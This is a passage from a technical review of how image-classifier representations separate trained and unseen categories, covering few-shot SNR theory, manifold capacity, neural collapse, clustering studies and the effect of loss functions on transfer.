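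The theory combines the geometry of the two concepts into a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Accuracy on new examples of the first concept is the share of a bell curve that lies below the SNR, so an SNR of 0 means 50% and an SNR of 1 means 84%. With m examples of each concept,

SNR = ½ (S + B/m) / √[(1/D + O₂ + N)/m + O₁]

**Signal (S)** is the squared distance between the centroids divided by the first concept's within-class variance.

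**Bias (B)** is the second concept's variance divided by the first's, minus 1. It is zero if the concepts are equally spread out. If the first concept is more spread out, B is negative and the first concept's examples are more likely to be misclassified.

**Dimension (D)** is the effective number of directions in which the first concept varies. (Earlier formulas used D for a distance.) You square the sum of the variances in all directions and divide by the sum of their squares. Ten directions with equal variance give a D of 10. If one direction has a variance of 90 and ten others each have a variance of 1, D is only about 1.2.

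**Signal–noise overlap (O₁ and O₂)** measures how much each concept varies along the line between the centroids. Avidan and colleagues' rotation almost eliminates this.

**Noise–noise overlap (N)** measures how far the two concepts vary in the same directions.

If two concepts have the same variance, S is simply 1 divided by their CDNV. The CDNV and the separability ratio therefore measure the signal and ignore the rest of the formula. The two round clouds with a ratio of 1.012 both have an S of 0.024, but the other terms give them very different accuracies:

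| Examples of each concept | Clouds filling 2,880 dimensions | Clouds filling 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 53% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 60% |
| No limit | 99.998% | 64% |

More dimensions help because a centroid averaged from five examples differs from the true centre in a random direction, and so does a new example. Mistakes happen when these two errors line up, which they often do in 20 dimensions, but in 2,880 they are nearly at right angles. The last row depends only on the overlap O₁, not on errors in the centroids.

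Li and colleagues report that the formula closely matched the errors of ResNet-50 on pairs of unfamiliar ImageNet objects. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2025), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, tested it on brain scans of eight volunteers, each of whom had looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. For 12 broad concepts, including food, sport and vehicles, they computed the SNR from 580 patterns of brain activity per concept and compared it with the error of classifiers that learned from five examples. The SNR predicted the error extremely accurately. It also predicted the error for about a million pairs of ImageNet concepts, using brain activity that a neural network had predicted from pictures.

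They then compared areas of the brain with layers of image networks. Across brain areas, the SNR tended to rise with the signal (a correlation of 0.48) and to fall slightly as dimension increased. In the first half of the image networks' layers, the SNR rose with dimension (0.40) and was unrelated to the signal. The last layers were more like the brain, with signal increasing and dimension falling.

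Across areas and layers, signal and dimension had a correlation of −0.86, so an improvement in one usually came with a loss in the other. In the higher visual areas, both changed considerably while the SNR barely changed. The CDNV would therefore indicate a change in separation, although a classifier learning from five examples would perform about equally well throughout.

Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, applied the theory to more abstract concepts: rules followed by rows of shapes, such as "the shape stays constant". They trained four kinds of network on 35 rules and tested them on five others. Each trial used a sample row and two candidate rows, and the network was right if its vector for the sample was closer to its vector for the candidate that followed the same rule. The theory matched the errors in all four kinds of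 network. In the best network, the signal for the new rules was much stronger after training, even though the dimension had fallen and the overlap had risen.

These tests show that the formula describes few-shot learning well. But you can't use it to forecast performance when you have only five examples of a concept, because you need many more to estimate the centroids, dimension and overlaps. Its practical use is in diagnosing why a classifier does badly on a new concept. The terms can show whether the centroids are too close, the variation fills too few dimensions, or too much of the variation lies along the line between the centroids.

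### How many concepts fit in a layer

Manifold capacity measures how easily linear classifiers can separate many concepts at once. In this literature, a manifold is the set of all vectors that a layer produces for one concept. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) describes a test that labels each concept plus or minus at random, then looks for a flat boundary with all examples of the plus concepts on one side and all examples of the minus concepts on the other. Capacity is the largest number of concepts per unit in the layer for which such a boundary very probably exists.

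If every concept were a single point, the capacity would be 2, so a layer with 2,880 units could handle 5,760 concepts. If each concept extended without limit in ten directions, the boundary would have to run parallel to all of them, and the number would drop to about 274. Real concepts fall in between. For concepts that vary in many directions, Li and colleagues give the approximation

capacity = (1 + 1/R²) / D

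where R is the concepts' radius relative to the distance between their centres and D is their dimension. With a D of 20 and an R of 1, the capacity is 0.1 and the layer can handle 288 concepts. Halving the radius raises this to 720.

The theory computes R and D from anchor points alone, so they differ from the ordinary radius and dimension of the cloud. Anchor points are what Chung and colleagues call the examples that determine where a boundary can go, as a few children at the edge of a group determine where you can stretch a rope between that group and the next. The anchor points differ from one random labelling to another.

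Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency (GLUE), which Chou, Kim and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency Reveals Structure and Computation in Neural Populations*, extends this approach. Its main measure is the critical dimension. To find it for two concepts, you project their vectors onto a random space with fewer dimensions and check whether a flat boundary still separates them. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions for which this works at least half the time, so a lower number means better separation. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, use GLUE to predict performance on unseen categories and give the formula as

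critical dimension = P × D / [Ψ × (1 + 1/R²)]

P is the number of concepts, and D and R again come from anchor points. Ψ, the utility, lies between 0 and 1 and is low when a network has compressed its concepts more than separating them requires. With two concepts, a D of 10, an R of 1 and a Ψ of 0.9, the critical dimension is about 11. Reducing R alone to 0.5 lowers the critical dimension to about 4.4.

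Ψ is needed because compression eventually stops helping. As R approaches zero, the rest of the formula would take the critical dimension to zero, but you can't separate even two points in a space with no dimensions. Ψ therefore also falls towards zero as concepts shrink to points. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) offers some reassurance about the estimates by showing that GLUE's measures track the true values on artificial clouds in 1,000 dimensions, with 200 examples in each of two classes.

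Dimension has opposite effects in the two theories. A high D helps a classifier that learns from a few examples, but it lowers capacity, because a boundary has to avoid every example of each concept, which is harder when the concepts extend in more directions. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the average error on new examples, while the second concerns whether an error-free boundary exists. Whether a layer's dimension is good or bad therefore depends on the task.

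Like any measure computed on training examples, capacity can also be high because the network has memorised those examples. Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image networks on data in which some of the labels were random. Early in training, the randomly labelled images had almost the lowest capacity possible when grouped by those labels. By the end, the networks had memorised the labels, and capacity had risen sharply in the last layers, although the images in each group had nothing in common. When Stephenson and colleagues grouped the same images by their true labels, capacity in those layers had fallen. Test images showed a similar pattern to this regrouped set, so measuring capacity on held-out images would have revealed the problem.

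## Testing trained and unseen image categories

Training rewards an image classifier for keeping its trained categories apart, so we would most expect to find conceptual separation among them. But training could also space the categories so evenly that the relations between them disappear.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described neural collapse in 2020. It occurs when training continues after a network already classifies every training image correctly. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, reviews the research and divides the process into four parts:

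1. The variance within each class shrinks towards zero, until all training images with the same label have nearly the same vector in the last hidden layer.
2. The class centroids spread out evenly. They end up equally far from their common average and equally far from one another.
3. The weights of the final step line up with the centroids. Each class has its own list of weights, which comes to point in the same direction as the class's centroid does from the common average.
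4. The classifier gives each image the label of the nearest centroid.

Researchers track the first part with the measure

NC1 = (1/K) tr(S_W S_B⁺)

where K is the number of classes, S_W is the covariance of examples around their own centroids, S_B is the covariance of the centroids around their common average, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. NC1 is a kind of average ratio of within-class to between-class variance, and it falls towards zero as the network collapses.

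Under the second part, if you draw an arrow from the common average to each centroid, the cosine similarity of any two arrows is exactly −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. With three classes this is −0.5, so the arrows are 120 degrees apart and the centroids form an equilateral triangle. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes it is about −0.001, so the arrows are almost at right angles.

Much of the theory uses a simplified model in which training can place each image's vector anywhere, regardless of what the image shows. The usual training penalty depends only on the probability the classifier gives the correct label, not on how the rest is divided among the wrong labels. The penalty therefore doesn't favor placing any two classes closer together than any other two, so the best arrangement is symmetrical.

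If a network with the labels "cat", "dog" and "car" collapsed completely, it would have perfect coherence but no relational order, because cats would be exactly as far from dogs as from cars. You couldn't compute a rank correlation with human similarity ratings, since all the distances between categories would be tied.

Real networks keep some structure partly because complete collapse is a limit, and training may stop well before it. The theory also describes training images, whereas researchers usually measure separation on new ones. But there is evidence that structure survives even in networks that have collapsed by the usual measures.

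### Ten classes from five labels

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five labels, without regard to meaning. Aeroplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on the five labels until its vectors formed five tight, evenly spaced clusters. They then tried to recover the original classes:

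1. They reduced the training images' vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE.
2. Within each of the five labels, they split the images into two clusters, without using the original classes.
3. They treated the ten clusters as ten new labels and trained a linear probe on the network's vectors to predict them.
4. They tested the probe on new images, using whichever matching of clusters to class names gave the highest accuracy.

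The probe classified more than 93% of the test images correctly, about as many as the same kind of network trained on all ten labels. The method requires knowing that each label covers two classes. Choosing the best matching of clusters to classes is a minor advantage, since with two clusters and two classes per label, there are only 32 possible matchings across the five labels.

The aeroplanes and dogs were very close together compared with the distance to the next label, but the small remaining variation was well organised. A PCA plot of all the images shows five compact clusters, while a separate t-SNE plot for each label shows two groups. The groups were still there after 1,000 passes through the training images. Anyone measuring a trained classifier should therefore also look inside each label, because a class with tiny within-class variance can still have internal structure.

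Another experiment by Yang and colleagues bears more directly on the relations between labels, rather than on hidden groups within a label. They split each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels, making twenty. Under complete collapse, the two halves of the cat class would be as far from each other as from the trucks. Early in training, the vectors formed ten clusters, one for each original class. By the end, the network had separated the halves, but they were still closer to each other than to other classes. This is an extreme case, since there is no real difference between the halves, but it shows that the content of the images can prevent the fully even spacing that the labels encourage.

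A third experiment used the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, each of which combines five related classes. The classes hidden within these superclasses were harder to separate than classes merged at random, and the ones that stayed mixed were ones people also find similar. In one vehicle superclass, bicycles and motorcycles overlapped with each other but were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters also overlapped.

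Nguyen and Kornblith found the same on a larger scale. In networks trained on 13 broad labels, the four ImageNet classes within each label were much easier to recover when the labels combined unrelated classes than when they followed a natural hierarchy. This may be because a network can recognise related classes by their shared features, but must learn separate features for classes that have little in common.

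These results don't hold for every network. Yang and colleagues found the hidden structure in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design, and its strength depended on the training settings. Nguyen and Kornblith recovered hidden classes from a VGG network, but most clearly at the first of its three final layers. Yang and colleagues examined the last hidden layer, which may be why they didn't find the structure in VGG.

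### Cats, dogs and cars

Ponde and colleagues compared 100 photographs each of cats, dogs and cars with the three concepts' activation blueprints. In both ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, the average KL divergence was lowest between photographs and their own concept's blueprint. When they compared the blueprints with one another, averaging the divergences in the two directions, cats and dogs were the most similar pair and cats and cars the least.

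The order of the blueprints could also arise in a collapsed network, so it doesn't rule out complete collapse. ImageNet has five labels for domestic cats and more than a hundred for dog breeds, so each of the three concepts combines several labels.

Suppose that a collapsed network has 1,000 evenly spaced centroids, each at a distance of 1 from their common average. If a concept's photographs are spread evenly over m labels, their directions largely cancel out, and the concept's own centroid is at a squared distance of only about 1/m from the common average. The squared distance between the centroids of two concepts is then about 1/m₁ + 1/m₂. With cats spread over 5 labels, dogs over 50 and cars over 4, the results are:

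| Pair | Squared distance between centroids | Average squared distance between photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 0.22 | 2 |
| Dogs and cars | 0.27 | 2 |
| Cats and cars | 0.45 | 2 |

The centroids are in the order that Ponde and colleagues report, although this network has no relational order. Dogs are close to every other category because their centroid averages so many labels. The effect depends on how many labels each category covers. If the cars covered ten labels, dogs would be closer to cars than to cats. The last column avoids this problem because any two photographs with different labels are equally far apart.

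Blueprints are open to this objection because they are rescaled centroids. But Ponde and colleagues' three distance measures gave the same order. If they averaged the distances over pairs of photographs, the natural way to get distances within a concept, the number of labels can't explain the order. Their result for dogs is also evidence against the objection. In a collapsed network, photographs of two breeds would be as far apart as photographs of a dog and a car. If their photographs cover many breeds, the low divergence within dogs means that the breeds share much of their activation pattern.

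### Rangoli and microscope images

Ponde and colleagues repeated the blueprint test with 100 photographs of rangoli and 100 microscope images. In both networks, these images diverged much more on average from their own blueprint than images of cats, dogs or cars did from theirs.

They also recorded which ImageNet label each network gave to every image. ImageNet has no correct label for the unseen categories, but a network that responded similarly to all rangoli would tend to give them the same wrong label. The most common label for rangoli covered 22% of the images with ResNet-50 and 14% with MobileNetV2. For microscopy, the figures were 15% and 12%. The five most common labels together covered 37–63% of the images in the unseen categories, compared with 89–99% for cats, dogs and cars.

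The second comparison is less fair than it looks, because Ponde and colleagues merged the labels for cat breeds, dog breeds and types of car before counting, but had no obvious way to do this for rangoli. Without merging, if the dog photographs were spread evenly over 25 breeds, each breed would cover only 4% of them, compared with 22% for rangoli. Merging could also raise the rangoli figure, for example if several of the labels were for patterned textiles. The predictions also aren't independent evidence, because the networks compute them from the same vectors used to calculate the divergences.

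The divergences don't depend on any merging of labels, so they are better evidence that the unseen categories are less coherent. But for these categories, Ponde and colleagues report only the average divergence from a category's own blueprint, not from the nearest other blueprint. If rangoli photographs had an average divergence of 1.0 from their own blueprint and 3.0 from the nearest other one, they would be more scattered than the cat photographs but still easy to tell from everything else.

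The silhouette score combines distances within a concept and distances between concepts. For each image, you take its average distance to the other images of the same concept (a) and its average distance to the images of the nearest other concept (b), then divide (b − a) by the larger of the two. If a is 1.0 and b is 3.0, the score is 0.67. The score is near 1 for a well-separated concept and near 0 for one that overlaps with its neighbour.

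The unseen images may also be more varied. Rangoli range from a few white lines to dense, brightly coloured flowers, and photographs of them may include a doorstep, lamps or people's feet. Variety is a less obvious explanation for the microscopy images, which all come from one collection of electron-microscope pictures of particles, a much narrower category than microscopy as a whole. Measuring the same images in an untrained network would help test this explanation, because a category that is scattered there too may just be visually varied.

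There are also only two unseen categories, and both look very different from most ImageNet photographs, so it's impossible to tell whether the missing labels are responsible. A kitchen gadget or a breed of cow that ImageNet lacks would also be unseen, but would look much more like the training images.

### Twenty-six datasets

The largest clustering study on this question is *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, by Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024). They ran 26 image datasets through networks trained only on ImageNet, clustered the resulting vectors with several standard algorithms, and compared the clusters with the datasets' true classes.

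Their main score is adjusted mutual information (AMI), which measures how much information an image's cluster gives about its class. It subtracts the amount expected from random clusters, so 0 means chance and 100 means that the clusters match the classes perfectly. The table gives scores for four versions of ResNet-50, averaged over the clustering methods. DINO is a form of self-supervised training, which uses unlabelled images. It trains a network to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph.

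| Dataset | Classes | Trained on labels | DINO | DINO, then labels | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 70 | 44 | 69 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 57 | 43 | 57 | 4 |
| Indoor and urban scenes | 10 | 58 | 50 | 56 | 4 |
| Satellite images | 10 | 66 | 74 | 62 | 22 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 71 | 70 | 67 | 37 |
| House numbers | 10 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Tumour tissue under a microscope | 32 | 26 | 43 | 22 | 14 |
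| Flowers | 102 | 62 | 78 | 59 | 13 |
| Aircraft models | 100 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 3 |

A category can form a cluster even if the network wasn't trained on it. The label-trained network, the closest match to those of Ponde and colleagues, did well on some categories far from anything in its training data. It grouped satellite images (66) better than the everyday animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 (57), but scored only 6 on house numbers. All three datasets have ten classes.

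On average, scores were lower on datasets further from the training images. The label-trained ResNet-50 averaged 58 on the five datasets closest to ImageNet and 37 on the eight most distant. But it averaged only 29 on six datasets that require very fine distinctions, such as between aircraft models or bird species, although these look much more like ImageNet photographs than the eight most distant datasets do.

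These comparisons are rough. Lowe and colleagues warn that they do not correct for some datasets being harder than others. They also chose the clustering settings on ImageNet images, which may favour datasets that resemble them. On handwritten digits, an untrained ResNet-50 scored 37 and the raw pixels scored 54, although they describe the scores of untrained networks as negligible. Much of the trained network's 71 may therefore reflect how simple the images are.

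One of their tests avoids differences between datasets by keeping the images and vectors the same and changing only how specific the labels are. In a collection of plant and animal photographs, the clusters matched broad groups such as kingdoms well but explained at most 10% of the information in the species labels. So whether an unseen category appears coherent depends partly on how broad it is. Microscopy images, for example, might form a tight cluster compared with street scenes, while the types of tumour within that cluster overlap.

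A low score can also mean that a network has grouped the images by something other than their category. Lowe and colleagues found that clusters of house-number images depended more on the colour and font of the digits than on which digit was shown.

Averages may also fail to capture the shape of an unseen category. For most trained networks, the clustering algorithms worked best after UMAP, which, like t-SNE, preserves neighbourhoods rather than distances. This suggests that the vectors lie along curved surfaces. If a category forms a long curve, its images can be far from their centroid on average, giving the category a high divergence from its blueprint, even if each image's nearest neighbours belong to the same category.

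### Labels can reduce separation

The two middle columns of the table show the effect of further training DINO networks on ImageNet's labels. The score rose from 44 to 69 for ImageNet but fell from 43 to 22 for tumour tissue. The images were the same, so their variety can't explain the drop.

Other networks changed in a similar way. Before training on labels, the self-supervised networks scored on average 9.8 points lower than the label-trained ones on datasets close to ImageNet, but 4.1 points higher on the most distant ones. Training on labels raised their scores on the close datasets by 11.1 points and lowered them on the distant ones by 5.8. These averages exclude networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, which did poorly before training on labels but improved on every kind of dataset afterwards. The significance tests treat every combination of network and dataset as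 a separate observation, which probably overstates the certainty because there were only eight distant datasets.

Part of the scatter that Ponde and colleagues found in microscope images may therefore come from training on ImageNet's labels, which does little to preserve distinctions that don't help predict those labels. This comparison is limited because tumour tissue differs from particles, and a clustering score doesn't measure divergence from a blueprint. Running Ponde and colleagues' test on a self-supervised ResNet-50 would show whether its representations of the rangoli and microscope images are more coherent.

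The cleanest way to test the effect of a label would be to train two networks on the same photographs and give only one of them a label for the category. Nguyen and Kornblith come close to this by comparing their networks trained on broad labels with others trained on the narrower classes, on images from four other datasets. The narrow labels clearly improved the clusters for cat and dog breeds, many of which were among those labels. They made little difference for flowers or for types of land use seen from above, which overlapped little with the labels. Having a label for a category seems to make it more distinct, as Ponde and colleagues suppose. But the networks still recovered most of the land-use and flower classes without such labels, and failed mainly on a dataset of 196 car models.

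Other training choices also affect the result. Nguyen and Kornblith compared nine ways of training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet's labels and found that using squared error as the loss produced the worst clusters on all four outside datasets. A finding from one or two downloaded networks may therefore depend on the training method.

Even the same training method can produce different clusters. Three training runs of one network, each from different random starting weights, had similar overall scores but often grouped different images together. The runs disagreed most when the hidden classes were related, which was also when separation was weakest. Measuring rangoli in several separately trained copies of ResNet-50 would show how much of the result is stable.

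### Sixty species without labels

The evidence on architecture is mixed. Nguyen and Kornblith recovered hidden classes less well from vision transformers than from ResNet-50, but they trained these networks on a fairly small set of labelled images. Lowe and colleagues reported an ImageNet score of 64 for a vision transformer trained with DINO and 44 for a ResNet-50 trained the same way, but they caution against ranking the architectures because the two networks differ in capacity. DINO was the best of their self-supervised methods for the transformer but the worst for ResNet-50, so it makes little sense to judge architecture and training method separately.

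More recent vision transformers do much better on difficult categories. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted, 2026) tested five of them on photographs of 30 mammal and 30 bird species, with 200 images per species. The images came from automatic wildlife cameras in 23 projects. Software had cropped each image to the animal, removing much of the background, and an ecologist had checked the species.

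The best method used DINOv3, reduced its vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, and clustered them without using the number of species. It scored 0.943 on the V-measure, which is 1 if every cluster contains a single species and every species forms a single cluster. If you gave each cluster one label, 94.6% of the clustered images would be labeled correctly. The clustering algorithm excluded only 1.14% of the images as outliers, whereas Lowe and colleagues found that the same algorithm often excluded half. Another clustering method, which was given the true number of species, raised the V-measure only to 0.958.

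This is a good result for categories as similar as species. However, it comes from the best of many combinations of network, dimensionality reduction and clustering method, so some of its lead may be luck. Wildlife cameras also take photographs in bursts, and several images of the same animal would make a species look more coherent than it is.

When Markoff and colleagues asked for more clusters than there were species, some of the extra clusters corresponded to young and adult animals, males and females, or different coats. A species can therefore have large within-class variance because the network distinguishes real subgroups. The same could be true of rangoli.

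It is harder to say whether these species were unseen. DINOv3 learned without labels, so none of the 60 species was a trained category in the sense used for ResNet-50, but it may have trained on many photographs of them. Lowe and colleagues left out its predecessor, DINOv2, because DINOv2's training collection overlapped with all the commonly used test datasets. DINOv3's success shows that a network can separate categories without labels for them, but not that it would do equally well on a kind of image it had never encountered.

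## Whether tight training clusters help on unseen categories

If you must choose a network before you have examples of a new category, you can only measure how well each network separates the categories it was trained on. Tight clusters on those categories may not carry over to new ones. Lowe and colleagues found that training on labels can improve the clusters of familiar categories while damaging those of distant ones. Kothapalli, however, lists transfer learning, which reuses a trained network for a new task, among the benefits of tight, well-separated classes.

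### Treating classes as examples

Galanti and colleagues argue from learning theory that tight clusters should extend to unseen classes. Learning theory usually explains why a network that does well on many randomly chosen images will probably do well on new images from the same source. Galanti and colleagues apply this reasoning to classes instead of images. If the training classes are drawn at random from a large pool, and the network forms tight clusters for many of them, it should also form tight clusters for two new classes from that pool.

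They measure tightness by the CDNV, which compares within-class variance with the squared distance between centroids. The proof has three steps:

1. A low CDNV on the training images implies a low CDNV on new images of the same classes, if each class has enough training images.
2. A low average CDNV over the training classes implies a low expected CDNV for two new classes from the pool, if there are enough training classes.
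3. A low CDNV for the new classes implies that a nearest-centroid classifier will make few mistakes on them, even if it learns from only a few examples.

Leaving out factors that change slowly, the bound in the second step has the form

average CDNV of new pairs ≤ average CDNV of training pairs + C / (Δ²√l)

Here l is the number of training classes and Δ is the smallest distance between any two class centroids in the pool. C depends on how large the activations and within-class variances can be, and on how many different functions the network could have learned. C also grows as Δ shrinks. Quadrupling l halves the last term.

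The theorem applies only to new categories that come from the same pool as the training categories. ImageNet's labels are mostly everyday objects and animals, and rangoli and electron-microscope pictures of particles don't come from that pool. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect tight clusters in those two categories, and the scatter that Ponde and colleagues found there doesn't contradict it.

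The bound is also numerically weak. If no class has a within-class variance above v, no pair can have a CDNV above v/Δ², whatever the network has learned. One part of the bound's last term equals this ceiling multiplied by

2(1 + 4M/Δ) √(ln(1/δ) / l)

where M is the length of the longest activation vector and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With δ at 5%, and centroids that are as long as possible and at right angles to one another, this factor falls below 1 only at about 175 training classes. If the closest centroids are M/2 apart, it takes about 970. With fewer classes, the bound is less informative than the ceiling.

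The third step is loose as well. For two classes and five examples of each, it limits the error to 19.2 times the CDNV, so it improves on guessing only if the CDNV is below 0.026. The made-up layer with cats at (0, 0) and dogs at (3, 0) has a CDNV of 0.11. A nearest-centroid classifier that uses the true centroids makes no mistakes on this layer, but the bound allows an error of 213%.

In a later paper, Galanti and colleagues point out a more basic problem with their first theorem. If the pool contains infinitely many classes and activations can't exceed some size, some centroids must lie arbitrarily close together. The expected CDNV can then be infinite even if hardly any pair of classes is difficult to tell apart. Their new theorem skips the CDNV of the new classes and directly limits the error of a nearest-centroid classifier. The training CDNV still appears in the limit, but the extra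 terms now grow with

(network complexity / Λ) × (n²/√m + 1/√l)

where m is the number of images per training class, n is the number of examples per new class, and Λ is the smallest distance between the centroids of the training classes, which anyone with the training data can measure.

For a collection the size of ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of about 1,300 images, and five examples of each new class, the last bracket is 0.69 + 0.03. The 0.69 comes from the n², which makes the bound worse as the classifier gets more examples. Galanti and colleagues attribute this to their method of proof. The complexity factor multiplies together the sizes of all the network's weight matrices and can be enormous. Galanti and colleagues call the bounds "typically loose" and offer them as a proof of concept.

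### Training on five classes or sixty

The experiments in the first paper are more informative than its bounds. Galanti and colleagues trained networks on 5 to 60 randomly chosen classes from several image collections, then measured the CDNV on the training classes and on new ones. They also tested the networks on tasks with five new classes and five labelled examples of each.

With more training classes, the CDNV on the new classes fell and accuracy on the new tasks rose, as the theory predicts. The CDNV on the new classes was still much higher than on the training classes, except for handwritten characters.

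The CDNV on the training classes showed the opposite trend. The networks trained on five classes had the tightest training clusters, because five classes are easier to separate than sixty, but they had the loosest clusters for new classes. Choosing the network with the lowest training CDNV would therefore give you the worst one for new classes.

Two of their benchmarks suggest how much the choice of new classes matters. CIFAR-FS and FC-100 both divide the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into training and test classes. CIFAR-FS does so at random, while FC-100 keeps all the classes in a superclass together, so its test classes are less like its training classes. With the same method and five examples per class, accuracy was 81% on CIFAR-FS and 57% on FC-100. This difference in similarity may not explain the whole gap, because FC-100's test classes come from only a few superclasses and so are also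 harder to tell from one another. The theorem describes a random split, but new categories in practice are often more like those in FC-100.

Galanti and colleagues also found the opposite effect. To avoid overfitting to the training data and classes, they chose a network from the first 60 passes through the data instead of continuing to about 100. This raised five-example accuracy by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points on three benchmarks.

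### Better on ImageNet, worse elsewhere

The classic evidence that tight clusters can hurt comes from Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different losses. A loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and the usual one for classifiers is softmax cross-entropy. The alternatives included:

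- label smoothing, which aims for slightly less than full certainty
- dropout, which randomly silences units in the last hidden layer during training
- penalties on large scores or large weights in the final step
- cosine softmax, which scores each label by the angle between two vectors
- squared error, which compares each score with a fixed target

Seven of the eight alternatives beat the usual loss on ImageNet, by up to 0.9 percentage points. Squared error made no significant difference. Kornblith and colleagues then froze each network and measured its transfer accuracy, the held-out accuracy of a linear probe, on eight other image collections. They also computed an index of class separation on ImageNet:

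R² = 1 − (average cosine distance within classes) / (average cosine distance between all images)

With 1,000 classes, nearly all pairs of images come from different classes, so the separability ratio is approximately 1/(1 − R²). This approximation fails when there are few classes. With two classes, half of all pairs come from the same class, so a ratio of 1.54 gives an R² of only 0.21, compared with 0.35 for 1,000 classes.

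The table shows five of the nine losses. The last three columns are transfer accuracies for 101 dishes, 196 car models, and 37 breeds of cat and dog.

| Loss | R² | Implied ratio | ImageNet | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 0.349 | 1.54 | 77.0% | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 1.72 | 77.6% | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| Penalty on scores | 0.601 | 2.51 | 77.7% | 68.1% | 48.3% | 92.3% |
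| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 2.79 | 77.9% | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 6.46 | 77.2% | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Across the nine losses, class separation and average transfer accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93. The network that separated ImageNet classes least had the most useful activations for other tasks. Its implied CDNV on the training classes is about 0.93, but Galanti and colleagues' limit on errors is informative only below 0.026.

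The nine losses differ in many ways besides separation, so a second experiment is more convincing. Cosine softmax divides every similarity by a temperature before converting the similarities to probabilities. Suppose an image's similarity to its own label exceeds its similarity to each of the 999 others by 0.5. At a temperature of 0.01, the score gap is 50 and the right label gets a probability of almost 100%. At 0.08, the gap is 6.25 and the probability is only 34%. Training at a high temperature therefore keeps pushing the classes apart long after they are easy to distinguish.

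When Kornblith and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08, R² rose from 0.562 to 0.770. Transfer accuracy fell from 45.1% to 25.7% for cars and from 82.2% to 63.2% for flowers, but ImageNet accuracy stayed between 77.5% and 77.6%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the drop.

The likely reason is that a tight cluster has lost differences that a new task needs. ImageNet has only a handful of labels for types of car. A network that gives every sports car nearly the same vector loses no accuracy on ImageNet, but it leaves a probe little information to tell one model of sports car from another. Tightening doesn't always destroy these differences, since Yang and colleagues recovered aeroplanes and dogs from a single collapsed label. But each of their labels contained only two well-separated classes, while there are 196 car models.

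Pets were an exception, with slightly higher separation giving slightly better results. Of the 37 breeds, 25 are also ImageNet labels, so tighter clusters for trained classes help with most of the task. In another test, Kornblith and colleagues retrained only the final step for the original 1,000 ImageNet classes, on 40 new images of each. The networks with more separation did better, and those trained with the ordinary loss did worst. The high-separation networks had, in effect, overfitted to the list of classes, although not to the particular training images.

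The penalty applies mainly to frozen networks. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained all the weights on each new task, the average accuracies for the nine losses ranged only from 85.1% to 86.4%. The losses had mainly changed the last third of the network, which full retraining changes substantially anyway.

### Layers that compress too much

If the damage is concentrated in the last layers, transfer accuracy should fall partway through a network. Masarczyk and colleagues (2023) and Harun and colleagues (2024) found such falls, known as the tunnel effect. As Chou and colleagues describe, these studies linked the falls to a drop in numerical rank, which is the number of directions in which the activations vary appreciably. Chou and colleagues count a direction if its variance is at least a thousandth of the largest.

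Suppose two unseen categories differ only in direction A, and a later layer removes A because no trained label depends on it. A linear probe on an earlier layer can tell the categories apart, but no classifier on the later layer can. This is another reason to measure every layer before concluding that a network does not separate an unseen category from others.

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) found that layers with stronger neural collapse were better for detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse for classifying new categories. They propose limiting collapse in the layers used for transfer and enforcing it in a separate part at the end of the network. A network designed this way could have loose clusters in one layer and tight ones in another, so a single tightness score for the whole network would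 not describe either layer accurately.

Chou and colleagues point out that these studies mostly compare layers within one network. Someone choosing between two networks needs to know whether the measures also work for comparing networks.

### Predicting transfer from the training classes

Chou and colleagues (2026) looked for measures of the trained classes that would predict performance on new classes. They trained networks of several designs, including ResNet, VGG and DenseNet, on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They trained each design 48 times with each of two optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights), covering every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and three random seeds. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and scored between 88% and 95% on new images of the same classes.

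They then measured transfer accuracy on CIFAR-100 and on shrunken ImageNet images. Networks with nearly the same CIFAR-10 accuracy could differ greatly in transfer accuracy, and CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted only weakly and inconsistently which would transfer better.

Networks consistently did better on new classes when they had higher values of three measures on the trained classes: the effective dimension and utility from GLUE, and the participation ratio, which is the effective number of directions in which a class varies (D in the few-shot theory). NC1, the usual measure of neural collapse, was a less reliable guide to performance on new classes. Numerical rank was a good guide in most but not all cases.

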